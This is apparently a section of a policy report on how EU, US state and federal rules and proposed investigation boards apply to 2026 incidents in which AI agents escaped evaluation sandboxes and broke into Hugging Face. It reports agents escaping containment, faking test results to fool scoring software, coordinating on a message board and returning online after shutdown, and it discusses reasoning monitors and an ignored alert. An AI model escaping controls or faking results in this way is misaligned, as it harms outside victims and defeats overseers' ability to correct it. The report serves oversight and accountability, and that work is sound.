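A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that power agents. Its duties began in August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not defer them. The strictest duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations could do so. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control and cyber offence, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*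 (2026). They must also evaluate and secure their models, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets specific deadlines for that phrase. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day, so this deadline would not have sped up the attribution.

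It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this one was. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Stolen production passwords do not obviously fit any of these. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI sent no formal report about the separate attack on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company.

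Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told them about their incidents before going public. Both accounts can be true, because a confidential report to the Commission does not reach Parliament or other possible victims unless officials pass it on.

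A report would have been far more useful in May. By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet and Hugging Face. If the law had required OpenAI to report such escapes within five days, officials could have known by 31 May, more than five weeks before the intrusion began. Officials would then have had good reason to contact OpenAI when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unidentified agent had attacked it.

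American pilots can report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, so that others learn of a danger before anyone crashes. A similar reporting rule for AI agents would need a clear trigger, such as any unauthorised connection to an outside system. OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the importance of the agents' message board even in July, so they might have reported nothing under a rule that let them judge whether an escape was serious.

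### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion ended. On 14 October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that it had begun sending developers requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models can break out of the environments they run in.

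The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

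The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Euronews noted that the attack on Hugging Face had affected customers in the EU.

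The comparison explains why the EU has an interest in the case, but it doesn't answer Scannell. The general-purpose duties apply only if a company places a model on the EU market, and breaking into a server with European customers does not place an agent on that market in any ordinary sense. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, but in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned this one.

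The Commission has a stronger argument about models that the companies also sell. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and a developer that must assess the model's risks could reasonably be expected to consider what it does in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Sol played only a small part, and EU rules may not cover the prototype (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

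The inquiries could still improve the explanation of the attack. In May 2026, European officials depended on developers to volunteer access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary from August, Agence Europe reports. The AI Office staff who work on AI safety, 40 people according to the same report, also have to supervise every other advanced model.

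### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks.

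SB 53 clearly covers some internal work. A large developer's framework must address the risks of using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments.

The Hugging Face intrusion, however, probably did not count as a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The intrusion could still qualify if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. California could cite the results that OpenAI's agents faked, but OpenAI could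 answer that the agents were mostly trying to fool the software that scored their tests.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). If the intrusion had been reportable and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July under New York's deadline and until 4 August under California's. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly on 21 July, within both deadlines.

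Such deadlines matter more for companies that would prefer not to disclose an intrusion than for the operators in the 2026 intrusions, who came forward. A fine gives the next operator a reason to do the same. A deadline that runs from discovery has no effect until the operator discovers the intrusion, so for Anthropic's January incident it would not have started to run until August.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. An audit might have found one of the gaps behind the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that the company monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most internal coding agents,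 but not of the agents in these evaluations. An auditor who asked for a list of unmonitored agents would have seen this gap, but might have missed it if they only checked whether OpenAI had kept its published promises. A yearly audit could also have missed it by finishing before OpenAI began the relevant training runs in May and June.

OpenAI's new policy addresses internal testing more directly than any of these laws. It requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When one of the most severe alerts goes off, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Staff found that the alert on 27 June was genuine but let the test continue. Under the new policy, they would have been expected to pause the test if the alert had ranked among the most severe.

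A pause alone might only have delayed the intrusion. After OpenAI's shutdown in early July, the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. The policy is also voluntary. SB 53 could give it legal force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

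### Government access before release

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers of the most capable models would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not impose any licensing requirement.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its best models for 19 days are unlikely to treat future requests as optional.

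No statute requires a licence, and a developer that refuses access does not break the order. This makes the arrangement harder to defend in one respect, because an ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria and usually allows appeals, so applicants can find out what they have to prove. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many runs officials consider enough, or whether they test the model alone or the finished product.

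The framework would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. It could also make similar accidents more likely. OpenAI runs tests such as ExploitGym partly to decide which safeguards a model needs before deployment, and developers will run more of these tests if a government demands more evidence about hacking ability. Any requirement to test for dangerous abilities should therefore include rules for containing the tests.

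*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes two bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced on 23 July. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. OpenAI could already slow or shut down its systems, but it did not understand early enough that it needed to.

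### Should a run be repeatable?

These laws require records, reports and assessments, but none appears to require a company to be able to repeat an agent's run. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act add a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to the explanation of the ban, it can cover a tool if such images are a foreseeable and "reproducible" outcome of using it. The word refers here to what the tool tends to do and creates no duty to preserve a particular run.

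Two other European provisions come closer to addressing non-determinism. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The voluntary code of practice asks developers to design evaluations that other researchers can reproduce, with consistent results under the same conditions. An evaluation would meet that standard if the agent broke the rules in about 8% of runs each time somebody repeated the test, even if no two transcripts matched.

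The argument for a stricter rule is that investigators need to rerun models to find the causes of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to have complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A legal duty would bar a company from deleting an embarrassing model before anyone could study it.

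Exact repetition is often impractical, though, because a company cannot preserve the rest of the internet. Hugging Face, for example, has rightly fixed the flaws the agents used. The rule could also slow companies' servers, and it would require them to store dangerous models and working attack code. Even an exact repeat would not show how often an agent behaves that way, and it would not have helped to attribute the Hugging Face attack.

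Aviation law offers a sensible comparison. It requires airliners to carry recorders that can survive a crash, but does not require airlines to be able to reproduce an accident exactly. Investigators use the recordings to set up simulations, and vary the conditions to see what would have changed the outcome.

A narrower duty to preserve evidence after a serious incident would provide most of the benefit. The company would have to keep the model, harness, prompts, settings and any saved copies of the environment, and let an independent investigator run them in isolation. The amended AI Act already allows the AI Office to order a company to keep data about products built on its own models, and to provide access and explanations. But officials can only give that order once they know about the incident, and by then the company may have deleted something important. A duty that began automatically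 would avoid this. In the Hugging Face case, it would have helped explain the attack but not prevent it.

### Access for outside investigators

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

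OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope matters as much as the right to publish, since the terms of METR and Redwood's earlier investigation kept them from studying the prototype's training.

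An embedded assessor might have helped before the attack. The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' behaviour in late May did not get the warning to the leaders who handled the July outage. An assessor whose job was to look for such behaviour, and who could publish the findings, would have had more reason to keep raising it, but would still have had to spot it among an enormous number of runs. After the attack, an assessor who already had access could have begun reading a full set of transcripts weeks earlier than METR and Redwood did.

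These arrangements depend on the companies' consent, unlike bank examinations, which a bank cannot call off. The main alternative is a public body modelled on air-accident investigators. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, inspired by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents and recommends changes. It can demand evidence but does not impose fines, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

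That separation addresses a common worry about incident reporting. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide weaknesses for fear that reporting them would bring punishment or a forced shutdown. The AI Office both receives incident reports and issues fines, so a company with a doubtful case has to decide whether to inform the body that could penalise it. Laseter's colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls, where companies also find defects that customers and regulators cannot see.

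Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, replies that voluntary practice leaves the important decisions to the companies with the strongest commercial reasons to move quickly. A law could combine the two positions by protecting what a company tells accident investigators and punishing it heavily for failing to report.

The United States set up a weaker board of this kind for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It examined several major hacks and published a harsh report about Microsoft, but it had no power to compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A board created by Congress, with the power to demand transcripts, would be harder to ignore or dissolve.

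It would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents at four developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from a sandbox or faking results. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It proposes reserving full investigations for the worst cases and using quicker, narrower reports to establish the basic facts.

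An AI board would have more trouble learning of incidents than air-accident investigators do, because an airliner crash is obvious, while some of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Unless companies had to monitor their agents and report escapes, the board would mostly investigate incidents that somebody happened to find.
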